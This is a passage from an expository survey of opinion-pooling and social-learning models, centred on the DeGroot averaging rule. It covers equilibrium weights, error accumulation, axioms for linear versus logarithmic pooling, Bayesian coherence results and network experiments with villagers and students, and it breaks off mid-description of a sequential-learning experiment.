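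Banerjee and Compte also find inefficient equilibria in which two people with equally good signals, A and D, never listen to anyone. If A started listening, the whole group would end up with D's opinion, which is no more accurate than A's, so A has no reason to start. But listening would not make A less accurate either, and the random process eventually leaves such equilibria. Banerjee and Compte exclude them by requiring everyone to have a speed above zero.

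To calculate their best speed, A needs to know how much influence the network gives each person and what speeds the others have chosen. Banerjee and Compte suggest instead that people who use one rule on many questions could learn from experience which speeds serve them well. But these people would have to find out the true answers afterwards, and with a long record of true answers they could also estimate better weights by regression, without restricting themselves to this family of rules.

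Speeds are simple to choose when links are mutual and each person weights their links equally, because influence is then proportional to degree. People with equally precise signals can set their speed to their own degree divided by the largest degree in the group. In the star this gives 1 for the centre and 2/5 for the others. If signals differ in precision, each person can multiply their degree by the variance of their own signal and scale the result by a common factor, without knowing how precise anyone else's signal is.

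Engineers who design networks of cooperating machines use a related method. Colla and Hendrickx (2024), in *On the Optimal Communication Weights in Distributed Optimization Algorithms*, describe the Metropolis weights, which give every link the weight

1/(1 + the larger of the two people's numbers of contacts),

without counting people as their own contacts. Everyone keeps the remaining weight on their own opinion. Since both people on a link give each other the same weight, everybody receives as much attention as they give, and the group agrees on the plain average. In the star each link gets 1/5, which produces exactly the repaired weights. People need only ask their neighbours how many contacts they have. In other networks, however, these weights can also change how people divide their attention among their neighbours, which the game doesn't allow.

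### How errors accumulate

People often misunderstand each other in consistent ways. Suppose that person i always hears the average of the opinions they listen to as ξᵢ points higher than it is. The error stays the same throughout a discussion, but it is zero on average over many questions. When everyone adjusts fully and hears correctly, the group's influence-weighted average opinion never changes. With errors, it moves by

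s₁ξ₁ + … + sₙξₙ

in every round. Unless the errors cancel exactly, everyone's opinion drifts off without limit.

If the centre of the star hears its neighbours' opinions as half a point higher than they are, the star's opinion eventually rises by about 0.15 points every round. The error raises the centre's opinion, its neighbours follow, and the centre then hears their higher opinions and adds the error again. The repaired star also drifts indefinitely, but only about half as fast, at 0.08 points per round.

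Errors that change at random from round to round also accumulate, although they push opinions in both directions. Kar and Moura (2007), in *Distributed Consensus Algorithms in Sensor Networks With Imperfect Communication*, study sensors that average their readings over noisy links. Longer averaging brings the expected result closer to the plain average but increases its variance. One of their remedies gives neighbours less and less weight over time, for example 1/t in round t. The variance added by the noise is then proportional to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds 1.65. With constant weights, it grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Smaller weights don't stop the drift from a persistent error, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit. The remedy also requires weights that change over time, which the family of rules excludes.

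Keeping some weight on one's first opinion stops the drift. Suppose two people both start at 50, hear each other one point too high and keep a weight of 1/10 on their first opinions. They settle at 59, since 1/10 × 50 + 9/10 × (59 + 1) = 59. With a weight of 1/100, they would settle at 149. A weight of m multiplies the error in hearing by (1 − m)/m, so a small weight still leaves people far from the truth.

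If only one person keeps such a weight, the drift stops, but everybody's final opinion then depends on that person's signal alone. The people who use the DeGroot rule in such a group add their errors to the discussion but none of their information. Let v be the variance of the persistent errors divided by the variance of a signal. *Consensus and Disagreement* proves that any m below v/(1 + v) is worse than v/(1 + v) itself, whatever the others do. The DeGroot rule sets m = 0, so it is never a best choice when there are persistent errors, however small.

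### How much weight people keep

In the case of two people, the equilibrium weight comes from comparing two quantities. If both keep a small weight m on their first opinions, each person's own signal gets a share of about 1/2 + m/4 in their final opinion. The information that each gets from the other includes an accumulated error with a variance of about 2v/m². Because of this error, each person wants their own signal to have a share of about 1/2 + (2v/m²)/4. The two shares are equal when m = 2v/m², so

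m ≈ (2v)^(1/3).

In any network, when errors are small, the equilibrium weights are of the order of the cube root of the error variance. If the error variance falls by a factor of a thousand, the weights fall only by a factor of about ten.

The weight that is best for the pair is higher. For small m, each person's variance is approximately

(1 + m²/4 + v/m²)/2,

where the m² term is the cost of mixing the signals unequally and the v/m² term is the cost of accumulated errors. The sum is smallest at m = (4v)^(1/4). The table shows the exact weights for two people and the resulting variance of each person's final opinion. Perfect pooling would give 0.5, and ignoring each other would give 1.

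| Standard deviation of errors, relative to signals | Equilibrium weight | Best weight for the pair | Variance in equilibrium | Variance at the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 13% | 0.514 | 0.505 |
| 10% | 23% | 35% | 0.565 | 0.541 |
| 20% | 34% | 45% | 0.601 | 0.575 |

Banerjee and Compte prove that in any equilibrium with errors, the group would gain if anyone put slightly more weight on their first opinion. People who lower this weight ignore the larger accumulated error they cause for others. They also ignore that their opinion becomes less useful to their neighbours, because it repeats more of what those neighbours already hear elsewhere. Banerjee and Compte describe this as free riding on the collective wisdom of the others.

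Most of the remaining disagreement comes from this choice, not directly from the errors. With errors of 1%, two people whose first opinions are 20 points apart end up about 0.6 points apart. If signals have a standard deviation of 10 points, the errors typically contribute less than 0.1 points directly to that gap.

Putting too little weight on first opinions can also push separate groups apart. *Consensus and Disagreement* models two large star networks that don't communicate, as a rough picture of Democrats and Republicans. When the outer members halve the weight on their own first opinions, the average squared gap between members of the same group falls to about a quarter, while the squared gap between the two groups' average opinions roughly quadruples. This happens because members follow their own centre more closely, and each centre's errors build up separately.

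### How far this justifies the DeGroot rule

Of the attempts to justify the DeGroot rule by what people want, this one comes closest, because people who care only about the truth choose exactly that rule. But they choose it from a small set of rules, and Banerjee and Compte acknowledge that they would choose the Bayesian rule if any rule were available. *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* derives constant weights without this restriction, but only for a state that keeps changing.

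Banerjee and Compte defend the menu by pointing out the risks of rules that change over time. Two people could pool their signals almost perfectly if one listened once and then stopped, while the other went on averaging. But this requires each to know their role. If messages sometimes get lost, a person who receives an opinion can't tell whether it already includes their own, and so doesn't know how much weight to give it.

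This is a fair point, but uncertain timing also makes the DeGroot rule less accurate. Suppose two people with equally good signals both have a speed of 1/2, which gives them equal influence when they update together. If the second person updates only every third round, their influence rises to 7/8, and the variance of the agreed opinion rises from 0.5σ² to 0.78σ². When people keep some weight on their first opinions, the timing makes no difference to their final opinions. So the argument for simple, robust rules favours the Friedkin-Johnsen rule over the DeGroot rule even when everyone hears the others' opinions correctly.

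The requirement of no errors is less damaging if discussions are short. Suppose that in the repaired star, signals have a standard deviation of 10 and persistent errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. After 20 rounds, the errors have typically moved the group's average opinion by about half a point, while the plain average of the signals typically misses the state by about 4.5 points. The DeGroot rule loses badly in the game because the payoff depends on opinions after endless discussion. With a shorter horizon, though, the slow speeds that make the repaired star efficient would become a disadvantage, because the outer people would want to learn from the centre sooner.

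## Whether principles of good reasoning require averaging

Some defenders of averaging start from conditions that any sensible way of combining opinions should meet, rather than from what people want, and then work out which rules meet them. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) describes this as the usual way to justify rules that treat everyone's opinion alike. The opinions are normally probabilities, such as the chance that each of several suspects committed a crime.

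### Axioms for the DeGroot rule and for its rival

Molavi, Tahbaz-Salehi and Jadbabaie (2018), in *A Theory of Non-Bayesian Social Learning*, derive the DeGroot rule from axioms of this kind. In their model there are finitely many possible states. In each round, people combine their own latest probabilities with their neighbours', then update the result on a new private signal by Bayes' rule. The axioms restrict only how people combine the probabilities.

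1. Imperfect recall: people use only the latest opinions and ignore all earlier ones.
2. Label neutrality: renaming the states makes no difference to how people combine opinions about them.
3. Monotonicity: if a neighbour's probability for one state rises, and their probability for no other state does, the person's own new probability for that state rises.
4. Separability: the new probability of a state depends only on the probabilities that people gave to that state.
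5. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the relative probabilities of any set of states depend only on the relative probabilities that people gave to those states.

Separability and independence of irrelevant alternatives conflict, although they sound alike. Suppose that one of three people committed a burglary, and two detectives combine their opinions with equal weights. The linear pool averages their probabilities for each suspect. The logarithmic pool multiplies the two probabilities for each suspect, takes the square root, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The last column shows the probability that the cook is guilty after an alibi clears the driver.

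| | Cook | Gardener | Driver | Cook, after the alibi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First detective | 60% | 30% | 10% | 66.7% |
| Second detective | 10% | 10% | 80% | 50% |
| Linear pool | 35% | 20% | 45% | 63.6% |
| Logarithmic pool | 35% | 25% | 40% | 58.6% |

If the detectives take account of the alibi before averaging, they get (66.7 + 50)/2 = 58.3% for the cook, not the 63.6% they get by averaging first. The linear pool violates independence of irrelevant alternatives because the detectives' earlier opinions about the driver still affect how it compares the other two suspects. The logarithmic pool gives 58.6% in either order, but it violates separability. If the second detective moves 30 points from the driver to the gardener, the logarithmic pool lowers the cook's probability from 35% to 30%, although neither detective has changed their mind about the cook. The linear pool keeps it at 35%.

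Molavi and colleagues prove that with three or more states, the first three axioms and separability imply a weighted sum of probabilities, as in the DeGroot rule. To see why, consider someone with a single neighbour, and let f(x) be the new probability of a state to which the neighbour gives x. By label neutrality f is the same for every state. If the neighbour gives x, y and 1 − x − y to three states, the new probabilities must add up to 1:

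f(x) + f(y) + f(1 − x − y) = 1.

If the neighbour moves everything from the second state to the first, the sum becomes

f(x + y) + f(0) + f(1 − x − y) = 1.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives f(x + y) − f(x) = f(y) − f(0). Increasing the input by y therefore changes f by the same amount wherever the input starts, so f is a straight line. The same argument works for each neighbour in a larger group.

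Replacing separability with independence of irrelevant alternatives leads to a weighted sum of log ratios instead. Suppose the neighbour thinks the cook twice as likely as the gardener, and the gardener three times as likely as the driver, which makes the cook six times as likely as the driver. If g turns the neighbour's ratios into the person's own, then g(6) must equal g(2) × g(3). The only increasing functions with this property for all ratios are powers, and the logarithm of a power of a ratio is a multiple of the log ratio. Molavi and colleagues call this rule log-linear learning.

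### What the axioms leave open

When there are only two states, neither of the rival axioms restricts anything, because the probability of one state determines the probability of the other. So for a single yes-or-no claim, these axioms give no reason to average probabilities instead of log odds.

The weights in both theorems may also change from round to round. To get the DeGroot rule, which has constant weights, we must add the assumptions that the rule does not depend on the date and that people who all agree keep their opinion. Keeping a unanimous opinion is easy to defend, but ignoring the date is harder to defend when the state is fixed.

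Molavi and colleagues describe imperfect recall as a departure from Bayesian rationality that fits how people behave, not as good reasoning. Suppose two people start out thinking a claim as likely as not, and each then finds independent evidence that makes the odds 4 to 1 in its favour. After they exchange opinions, both rightly hold odds of 16 to 1. In the next round, each hears "16 to 1" from the other. If they remember the earlier reports, they can see that 16 is the product of the two 4s, so the other person has found nothing new. If they see only the latest opinions, they can't tell whether the other person has found more evidence.

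Molavi and colleagues prove that on certain networks, if everyone knows the network and knows that everyone is rational, Bayesian agents satisfy the axioms of label neutrality, monotonicity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. The network must be one where, if information can reach one person from another by two separate routes, the two are also in direct contact. The agents' opinions are then weighted sums of log ratios, but the sums include old reports, sometimes with negative weights. A star meets the condition because only one route connects any two people. So on a star, a rational person violates imperfect recall but satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, while someone who follows the DeGroot rule satisfies imperfect recall but violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

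Long-run success doesn't settle the choice either, because Molavi and colleagues show that people learn the true state under both rules if informative signals keep arriving and each person's weights add up to 1 and don't shrink too fast. In a log-linear rule, if the weights add up to more than 1, early evidence counts for too much and the group may become certain of a false state, while if they add up to less than 1, people stay uncertain forever. Oukaci, Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides (2026), in *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Heterogeneous and Time-Varying Aggregation Rules*, extend the result to groups whose members use different rules and change them over time. In their model, a stream of new evidence eventually corrects the mistakes people make in combining opinions, but the original DeGroot model has no such stream.

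### Evidence before or after averaging

For yes-or-no claims, the result also depends on whether people average before or after seeing evidence. Suppose Maya gives a claim a probability of 0.2 and Tom gives it 0.8. Both then see evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so Bayes' rule multiplies their odds by four. Maya's odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1, a probability of 0.5, and Tom's rise from 4:1 to 16:1, a probability of about 0.94. If they now average their probabilities, they get about 0.72. If they had averaged before seeing the evidence, both would have started at 0.5 and moved to 0.80.

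The same opinions and the same evidence therefore lead to two different answers. Averaging log odds gives 0.80 in either order, because the evidence adds the same amount to everyone's log odds, and adding it before or after averaging makes no difference when the weights sum to 1. Statisticians call rules with this property externally Bayesian.

The logarithmic pool has a different fault, which is that its result can depend on how the suspects are grouped. Suppose the second detective now gives the cook 10%, the gardener 40% and the driver 50%. Pooling over the three suspects gives a 73% probability that the cook or the gardener did it. If someone asks the detectives only whether the driver did it, the pooled probability that it was one of the other two is 75%. The linear pool gives 70% both times. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that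 no formula is both externally Bayesian and unaffected by grouping. Copying one person's opinion and ignoring everybody else's has both properties, but it isn't pooling.

Linear pooling can also make two events dependent when everyone agrees they are independent. Suppose Maya and Tom agree that rain on Saturday and a train strike on Monday are independent. Maya gives each event a probability of 0.2 and Tom gives each 0.8. The probability of both events is 0.04 for Maya and 0.64 for Tom, so their average is 0.34. But each event has an average probability of 0.5, so if they were independent, the probability of both would be 0.25. The logarithmic pool gives 0.25.

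One defence covers both the timing problem and the loss of independence. Suppose a listener believes that either Maya or Tom has the right probabilities and that each is equally likely to be the one. The plain average is then the listener's correct opinion. Rain on Saturday would be a sign that Tom is the one to trust, and that makes a strike on Monday more likely too, so the two events should be connected. The order of averaging and updating stops mattering as well, because the evidence in the first example was 2.125 times as probable on Tom's view as on Maya's. The listener should raise Tom's weight from 0.5 to 0.68, and the average of the updated opinions becomes

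0.32 × 0.5 + 0.68 × 0.94 = 0.80.

Steele (2012), in *Testimony as Evidence*, mentions changing the weights in response to evidence as a possible remedy. Changing them this way makes linear pooling consistent with Bayes' rule but rules out the DeGroot rule, whose weights are fixed.

### Respect and dogmatism

The philosopher Keith Lehrer argued that refusing to average is unreasonable in itself. As Kelly (2006) describes Lehrer's view, people who share information and have even minimal respect for each other as judges cannot rationally disagree, and should revise their opinions until they agree. Lehrer developed the idea with the mathematician Carl Wagner in *Rational consensus in science and society* (Lehrer and Wagner, 1981), which uses the same repeated averaging as the DeGroot model.

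Their argument starts after people have shared all their evidence and still disagree. Respecting someone as a judge of the question means giving their opinion some positive weight. People who refuse to move are in effect averaging with a weight of 1 on themselves and 0 on everyone else, which treats the others as worthless judges. So anyone who respects the others has to average. If the new opinions still differ, the others deserve no less respect than before, so the same reasoning applies again. Repeated averaging brings the group to a consensus, and anyone who stops early is being dogmatic.

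Steele reports a theorem of Wagner's that supports the step from giving weight to other people's opinions to averaging them. If a person's new probability for an event depends only on the probabilities that people gave to that event, and is zero whenever everyone gave it zero, then it must be a weighted average of those probabilities. The first condition is much the same as separability, so the theorem has the same weakness. Someone who prefers independence of irrelevant alternatives can show respect by giving other people's log odds a positive weight. Gilardoni and Clayton (1993), in *On Reaching a Consensus Using DeGroot's Iterative Pooling*, prove that repeated logarithmic pooling reaches a consensus under essentially the same conditions as repeated averaging. Even if respect does require people to keep pooling, it doesn't determine which pool they should use.

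The second round of averaging raises a bigger difficulty. Suppose Maya starts at 0.2 and gives a weight of 3/4 to her own opinion and 1/4 to Tom's, while Tom starts at 0.8 and weights them equally. After one round she holds 0.35 and he holds 0.5. Both have now used both original opinions, so they disagree only about how much weight each opinion deserves. If Maya averages again with the same weights, she moves to 0.3875. This is equivalent to giving 11/16 to her original opinion and 5/16 to Tom's, so she has in effect moved her weights a quarter of the way towards his.

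In the second round, then, Maya and Tom in effect average their opinions about which of them is the better judge, and Maya has to give Tom's opinion the same weight as she gave his view of the claim itself. She has no general reason to do so, because Tom may be an excellent chemist and a poor judge of chemists. If Maya respects his chemistry but not his opinion of their relative merits, she can stop after one round without being dogmatic about the claim. Tom would then keep moving towards her, and they would agree on 0.35 instead of the 0.4 that constant weights produce. Allowing different weights in every round makes the argument from respect more plausible, but the agreed opinion then depends on a long series of judgements about judges, which people are unlikely to have.

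The star shows another way to give a report no weight without disrespecting anyone. A rational centre ignores its neighbours in round two, but it would listen to them again if they learned something new. Lehrer and Wagner can reply that their argument doesn't apply to the star because the people in it haven't shared all their information. But then the argument also doesn't apply to most of the situations in which economists use the DeGroot rule, where people listen to others because they lack information.

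The agreement itself is also not evidence for the claim, because repeated averaging brings any strongly connected and aperiodic group to a consensus whether the claim is true or false. Agreement between people with separate evidence is some evidence, as with Abigail and Benjamin's coin, but averaging ignores it. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, object that averaging rules out this kind of "synergy", because nobody can end up with a more extreme opinion than the most extreme one in the group.

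Lehrer and Wagner's argument works better for disagreements that don't concern facts, such as how a committee should divide a budget. The members have no evidence to count twice, and they might reasonably regard repeated averaging as a fair way to compromise. Elkin and Pettigrew's *Opinion Pooling* (2024) starts from the observation that a group sometimes needs a single set of opinions. A group that has to act may accept a pool that none of its members believes, but under the DeGroot rule each member adopts the average as their own belief.

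### When a Bayesian can average

DeGroot himself studied whether averaging is consistent with Bayes' rule. He began the work with the statistician Philip Dawid, and after DeGroot's death in 1989 the result appeared in *Coherent Combination of Experts' Opinions* (Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera, 1995). They define an expert as someone who started with the same beliefs as you and has since learned at least as much. If you heard from only one expert, you would adopt her probability as your own. They examine what probability you should adopt when you hear from two experts who have learned different things.

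Suppose you plan to give a weight of 0.4 to each expert and 0.2 to your own starting probability of 0.5. The first expert says 0.7, and for the moment you adopt that. You can't expect the second expert's report to move you in any particular direction, since if you did, you should have moved already. So your average final opinion must still be 0.7. Your plan achieves this only if you expect the second expert to say 0.8 on average, because

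0.4 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7.

By the same reasoning, if you heard the second expert say 0.8 first, you would have to expect the first to say 0.95. Whichever expert you heard first, you would have to expect the other's opinion to be, on average, 1.5 times as far from 0.5. That is impossible, because the square of the correlation between the experts' opinions would then be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, and it can't exceed 1.

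Dawid and colleagues prove that the weights in a coherent linear pool can't all be positive. If you drop your starting probability and use positive weights that add up to 1, then whatever probability one expert gives, the other must on average give the same, which is possible only if they always agree. The result also covers someone who averages their own opinion with a neighbour's, since they can count themselves as one of the experts. Under these assumptions, the DeGroot rule is coherent only when the two always agree.

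One of their examples shows where the missing weight goes. Two experts think at first that a coin's bias is equally likely to take any value. Each then watches eight tosses that the other doesn't see, and each sees six heads. Each now gives a probability of 0.7 to heads on the next toss. Somebody who had seen all sixteen tosses would say 13/18, or about 0.72. In terms of the experts' reports, this is

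5/9 × 0.7 + 5/9 × 0.7 − 1/9 × 0.5 = 0.72.

Both reports include the shared starting belief of 0.5, so the formula subtracts it once. If each expert had watched 100 tosses, the weights would be about 0.505, 0.505 and −0.01, and the plain average would be almost exactly right. The first round of averaging in the star needed no such correction because people had no shared belief at the start. If they had shared a substantial one, that round would also have needed a negative weight.

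According to a later argument, averaging is compatible with Bayes' rule only if the experts always make the same report. Dawid and Mortera (2020), in *Resolving some contradictions in the theory of linear opinion pools*, found a mathematical error that invalidates the argument's main result. The reasoning about the two factors still rules out pools with only positive weights, but pools with one negative weight, like the one for the coin, are coherent.

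Defenders of averaging can also reject the assumption that everyone started with the same beliefs. Romeijn (2020), in *An Interpretation of Weights in Linear Opinion Pooling*, drops it and considers one person listening to one peer. Suppose Maya holds a probability r for a claim, and Tom's opinion q is uncertain to her. She is a Bayesian who averages with a weight w on Tom exactly when she believes that his saying q is

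1 − w + w(q/r)

times as likely if the claim is true as it is overall. If she holds 0.5 and gives Tom a weight of 0.4, his saying 0.8 has to be 1.24 times as likely if the claim is true. Bayes' rule then takes her to 1.24 × 0.5 = 0.62, which is also 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8. She must also expect Tom's opinion to equal hers on average, which is reasonable if she trusts him at all.

Romeijn gives a meaning to the weight on a peer's opinion. Under certain assumptions, it equals the peer's truth-conduciveness, which is the probability that they say yes when the claim is true minus the probability that they say yes when it is false. If Tom says yes 70% of the time when a claim is true and 30% of the time when it is false, his weight is 0.4. After he says yes, which counts as an opinion of 1, Maya moves from 0.5 to 0.7, as Bayes' rule requires. This interpretation answers a common complaint about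 pooling. Dietrich quotes the statisticians Genest and Zidek, who found "no definite indications" for choosing or interpreting the weights. It is also a reason for changing the weight after the first round. If Tom merely repeats his yes, he would do so whether or not the claim is true, so his truth-conduciveness is now zero and his weight should be zero too.

Steele defends averaging against the related objection that it treats advisers who reached their opinions separately the same as advisers who copied each other. A person can use different weights for the two groups, or for different subjects. Any single act of averaging then matches some Bayesian update. But the weights have to depend on more and more factors. In one of Steele's examples, someone gives 40% to one claim and 30% to another, and thinks the two slightly less likely to be true together than if they were independent. An expert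 on the first claim says 80%, an expert on the second says 60%, and both get a weight of one half. The person then gives the first claim 58.4% if its expert speaks first and 59.3% if that expert speaks last. To remove this difference, the weights must depend on who has already spoken.

A fixed weight also makes the same testimony count as different evidence for different people. If an expert with a weight of one half gives a probability of 0.8, a listener at 0.2 moves to 0.5, which quadruples their odds. A listener at 0.8 doesn't move, and one at 0.9 falls to 0.85. Steele proposes that the same testimony in the same context should always multiply the listener's odds by the same factor, which ordinary linear averaging doesn't do. She ends by asking whether averaging is worth using as a shortcut if people must work out all these dependencies before choosing the weights.

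Romeijn and Roy (2018), in *All agreed*, defend the repetition itself. They give repeated pooling a Bayesian rationale by representing it as a process through which people come to have common knowledge of each other's opinions, like the exchange of probabilities in *We Can't Disagree Forever*. In such an exchange, people change their opinions because they learn something from each new announcement. Maya and Tom's second round can't work this way if they know each other's weights. Maya knows that Tom started at 0.8, heard her say 0.2, and weights the two equally, so she can work out that he will say 0.5. A Bayesian doesn't change her mind on hearing what she already knew she would hear, so Maya should stay at 0.35, but the DeGroot rule moves her to 0.3875. Her second move can be rational only if she can't be sure what Tom will say, for example because he may have thought of a new argument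 since they last spoke.

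## What experiments show about how people combine opinions

The DeGroot rule could describe people well even if they have no good reason to follow it. To test whether it does, experimenters give each member of a group a private signal, let everyone see some of the others' guesses, and ask for new guesses over several rounds. Since the experimenters know every signal and who sees whose guesses, they can compare people's guesses with what averaging and Bayesian reasoning would produce.

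### Numerical estimates in groups of four

Two research teams ran such experiments with numbers and disagreed about who has influence. *Influential Listeners* (Corazzini, Pavesi and colleagues, 2012) studied people in networks of four. Chandrasekhar and colleagues describe the task as estimating the average of the four signals. The most influential people were those who listened to many others. Persuasion bias, where people treat repeated information as new, predicts that the most influential would be those whom many others heard.

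Brandts and colleagues then put 76 students in Valencia in the same unbalanced network. Each group of four had a drawing of the network and tried to find four hidden numbers, one after another. For each number, everyone received a signal that was typically about 20 points off, and then guessed sixteen times, seeing their neighbours' guesses after every round. A perfect guess earned €4, and the payment fell with the squared error.

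The table shows who hears whom and how much each person's signal counted in the group's later guesses. Rational groups would give every signal a weight of 25%.

| Person | Hears | Heard by | Persuasion bias predicts | Corazzini and colleagues | Brandts and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2, 3 and 4 | 42% | 27% | 46% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 10% | 20% | 3% |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | 4 | 16% | 22% | 21% |
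| 4 | 1 and 3 | 1 | 32% | 31% | 29% |

The weights that Corazzini and colleagues found are closer to equal weights than to the weights that persuasion bias predicts. The four gaps add up to 16 percentage points when measured from equal weights and 32 when measured from the prediction. For the students in Valencia, the totals are 51 and 19 points, so their weights are closer to the prediction.

Brandts and colleagues had already tested 64 students in Barcelona on a different network that separates the two explanations more clearly. In this network, one person hears all three others, but only two of them hear that person. Persuasion bias predicts a weight of 19% for this person's signal, and the model that Corazzini and colleagues fitted to their data predicts 33%. The estimated weight was 22%. In a ring of four, where persuasion bias and rational reasoning both imply equal weights, Brandts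 and colleagues could not reject equal weights.

None of these groups agreed exactly, even after sixteen rounds. In Barcelona, the standard deviation of the final guesses was below 10 points in roughly three quarters of cases.

The results may differ because the tasks did. In Corazzini and colleagues' experiment, perfect reasoning led to the correct answer, because the answer was the average of the signals. In Brandts and colleagues' experiment, even the average of the signals usually missed the hidden number, and the students did not know how reliable the signals were. Brandts and colleagues suggest that this may have led their subjects to put in little effort and rely on a simple rule.

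The payments also gave the students little reason to work out which opinions were repeats. In the network in the table, persuasion bias gives the final estimate a variance of 0.31σ², compared with 0.25σ² for the plain average. With errors of about 20 points, this difference would cost a student only about 12 cents per hidden number under the payment formula. The students' behaviour is therefore weak evidence of what people do when a mistake is expensive.

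### Majority guesses in villages and at a university

Chandrasekhar and colleagues tested a coarser version of the DeGroot rule, in which people share a yes-or-no guess instead of a number. Under this rule, each person adopts the majority view among their own last guess and their neighbours' in every round. The subjects were 665 villagers in the Indian state of Karnataka and 350 students at ITAM, a highly ranked university in Mexico City.

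Groups of seven tried to guess which of two bags the experimenters had chosen. One bag held five yellow balls and two blue ones, and the other held two yellow and five blue, so a ball drawn from the chosen bag had a five in seven chance of being the more common colour in that bag. Everyone saw a map of the whole network and kept a record of their neighbours' earlier guesses. A game lasted six rounds on average. In India, a correct guess earned 100 rupees, which with a small participation fee came to just under a day's wage.

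The best evidence comes from situations where the DeGroot and Bayesian models make different predictions. One such situation involves what Chandrasekhar and colleagues call a clan, a set of people who each have more links inside the set than outside it. Suppose a clan member has three friends inside the clan and two outside, and everyone in the clan guesses yellow. Counting the member's own guess, four of the six guesses are yellow, so a majority follower never changes, whatever the two outsiders guess. A Bayesian agent might infer from the outsiders' guesses that most signals were blue.

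| Situation | What the majority rule or Bayesian reasoning implies | Indian villagers | Mexican students |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clan agrees on a wrong guess that Bayesian agents would change | Majority followers always stay | 95% stayed | 30% stayed |
| Someone can work out what most signals were, but the majority rule tells them to change | Bayesian agents never change | 95% changed | 60% changed |
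| Someone's neighbour has all their information and more | Bayesian agents copy the neighbour | 83% failed to copy | 55% failed to copy |

*A Comment on "Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks"* (Agranov, Gillen and Persitz, 2024) corrects the theory behind the last row. It shows that copying a better-informed neighbour is not always best, because the same news may arrive sooner by another route. The correction does not change any of the figures.

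Chandrasekhar and colleagues also estimated what share of people were Bayesian, assuming that everyone else followed the majority. Their estimates were 10% for the villagers and 50% for the students, with standard errors of 13 and 18 percentage points. The share among the students could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 85%. The students had far more education, but the two experiments also differed in country, year and setting, so education may not explain the difference.

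The Bayesian agents in this comparison assume that nobody ever makes a mistake, yet in the second round, where both models imply following the majority, about 13% of guesses went against it. Chandrasekhar and colleagues wanted to let the agents allow for mistakes, but calculated that this would take a computer about 377 million years for groups of seven, compared with four and a half hours for groups of three. The 10% and 50% are therefore shares of people who reason as if their neighbours never made mistakes. Someone who sensibly doubts their neighbours could be classified as a DeGroot type.

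### Does knowing the network matter?

The DeGroot rule uses only the opinions a person hears, so knowing the structure of the rest of the network should make no difference to someone who follows the rule. Grimm and Mengel (2020), in *Experiments on Belief Formation in Networks*, tested this by varying what subjects knew about the network. Subjects were in groups of seven, connected as a star, a circle or a kite, and exactly four of the seven signals were correct. Some subjects knew only their own neighbours, some also knew how many links people had, and some saw the whole network.

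In one experiment, giving participants information about the structure of their network changed the share of correct guesses, contrary to the DeGroot rule. The rule still matched more individual decisions than the Bayesian model did, but both models correctly predicted only 25% to 30% of the beliefs on which groups agreed.

Grimm and Mengel found that people discount their neighbours' opinions when these overlap, though more crudely than a Bayesian agent would. Under the rule they propose, people whose neighbours also know each other give more weight to their own signal and less to each neighbour, with all neighbours weighted equally. Someone whose friends all talk to each other is likely to hear the same information several times, so this adjustment is sensible, and it requires little arithmetic. Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2026) report in *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information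 Aggregation in Networks* that the rule also did better than both standard models in two further networks.

### Larger groups

The size of the group seems to affect which model fits. In the earlier work surveyed by Agranov and colleagues, Choi, Gale and Kariv found that a Bayesian model fitted networks of three people well once it allowed for mistakes. Choi and colleagues (2023) found that the naive model did much better than the Bayesian one in three networks of 40 people. This is what one would expect if people reason carefully when they can and use a simple rule when the problem gets too hard.

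Agranov and colleagues' own experiment complicates this picture. More than 800 people in the United States and Israel played in networks of 18. The networks included a star, two tight groups joined by a single link, and one where everyone saw everyone else's guesses. Signals were right 70% of the time. People saw the network and all their neighbours' past guesses, and a game normally ended once nobody had changed their guess for three rounds. A correct guess in a randomly chosen round paid $20 and a wrong one $5.

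In the second round, the Bayesian model and the majority rule again imply the same choice, so any departure counts against both. People whose first guess was in the minority among those they could see stuck to it too often, though less often when the majority was large. In the third round, people often failed to copy a neighbour who had seen more than they had. Agranov and colleagues tried adding noise to the Bayesian model, having people put more weight on their own opinions, letting the weights change over time, and assuming a mix of Bayesian and naive people. None of these versions matched the data.

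Networks with one person at the centre did badly even when a large majority of people had correct signals, because the central person often ignored the majority and the others often ignored the central person. In a further treatment, Agranov and colleagues gave the central person no signal and told everybody so, and the group's guesses improved. In the original games, central people who were in the minority often failed to follow the majority, and this treatment removed more than 70% of those errors. The others also copied the central person more often.

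In Anunrojwong and Sothanaphan's model, it is also better for the central person to have no private signal, but the reason is double counting. In the experiment, the reason was that the central person held on to a private signal and the others suspected this.

In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) studied how accurately whole groups make numerical estimates. In decentralised networks, where everyone had the same number of contacts, the group's average estimate became more accurate as people exchanged opinions. In centralised networks, the group moved towards the central person's estimate and was more likely to become less accurate.

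The second finding fits the DeGroot rule directly. The first, that the group's average improved, does not follow from equal weights, because averaging with equal weights leaves the group's average unchanged in a network where everyone has the same number of connections. Becker and colleagues explain the improvement by the fact that people whose first estimates were more accurate changed them less. The DeGroot rule can produce this result if people put the right weights on their own opinions, because those who adjust more slowly have more influence. But these weights would have to depend on how much people know about each question, instead of staying the same across questions.

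### People who guess once, in order

Dasaratha and He (2019), in *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning*, tested the mistake behind persuasion bias in a different setting. In each network, forty people guessed one after another which of two states was true, using a private signal and the guesses of some of the people before them. Each person had a 25% chance of seeing any given predecessor's guess in sparse networks and a 75% chance in dense ones. The subjects knew these chances and earned rewards for accuracy. The 2018 draft reports 130 networks of each kind.

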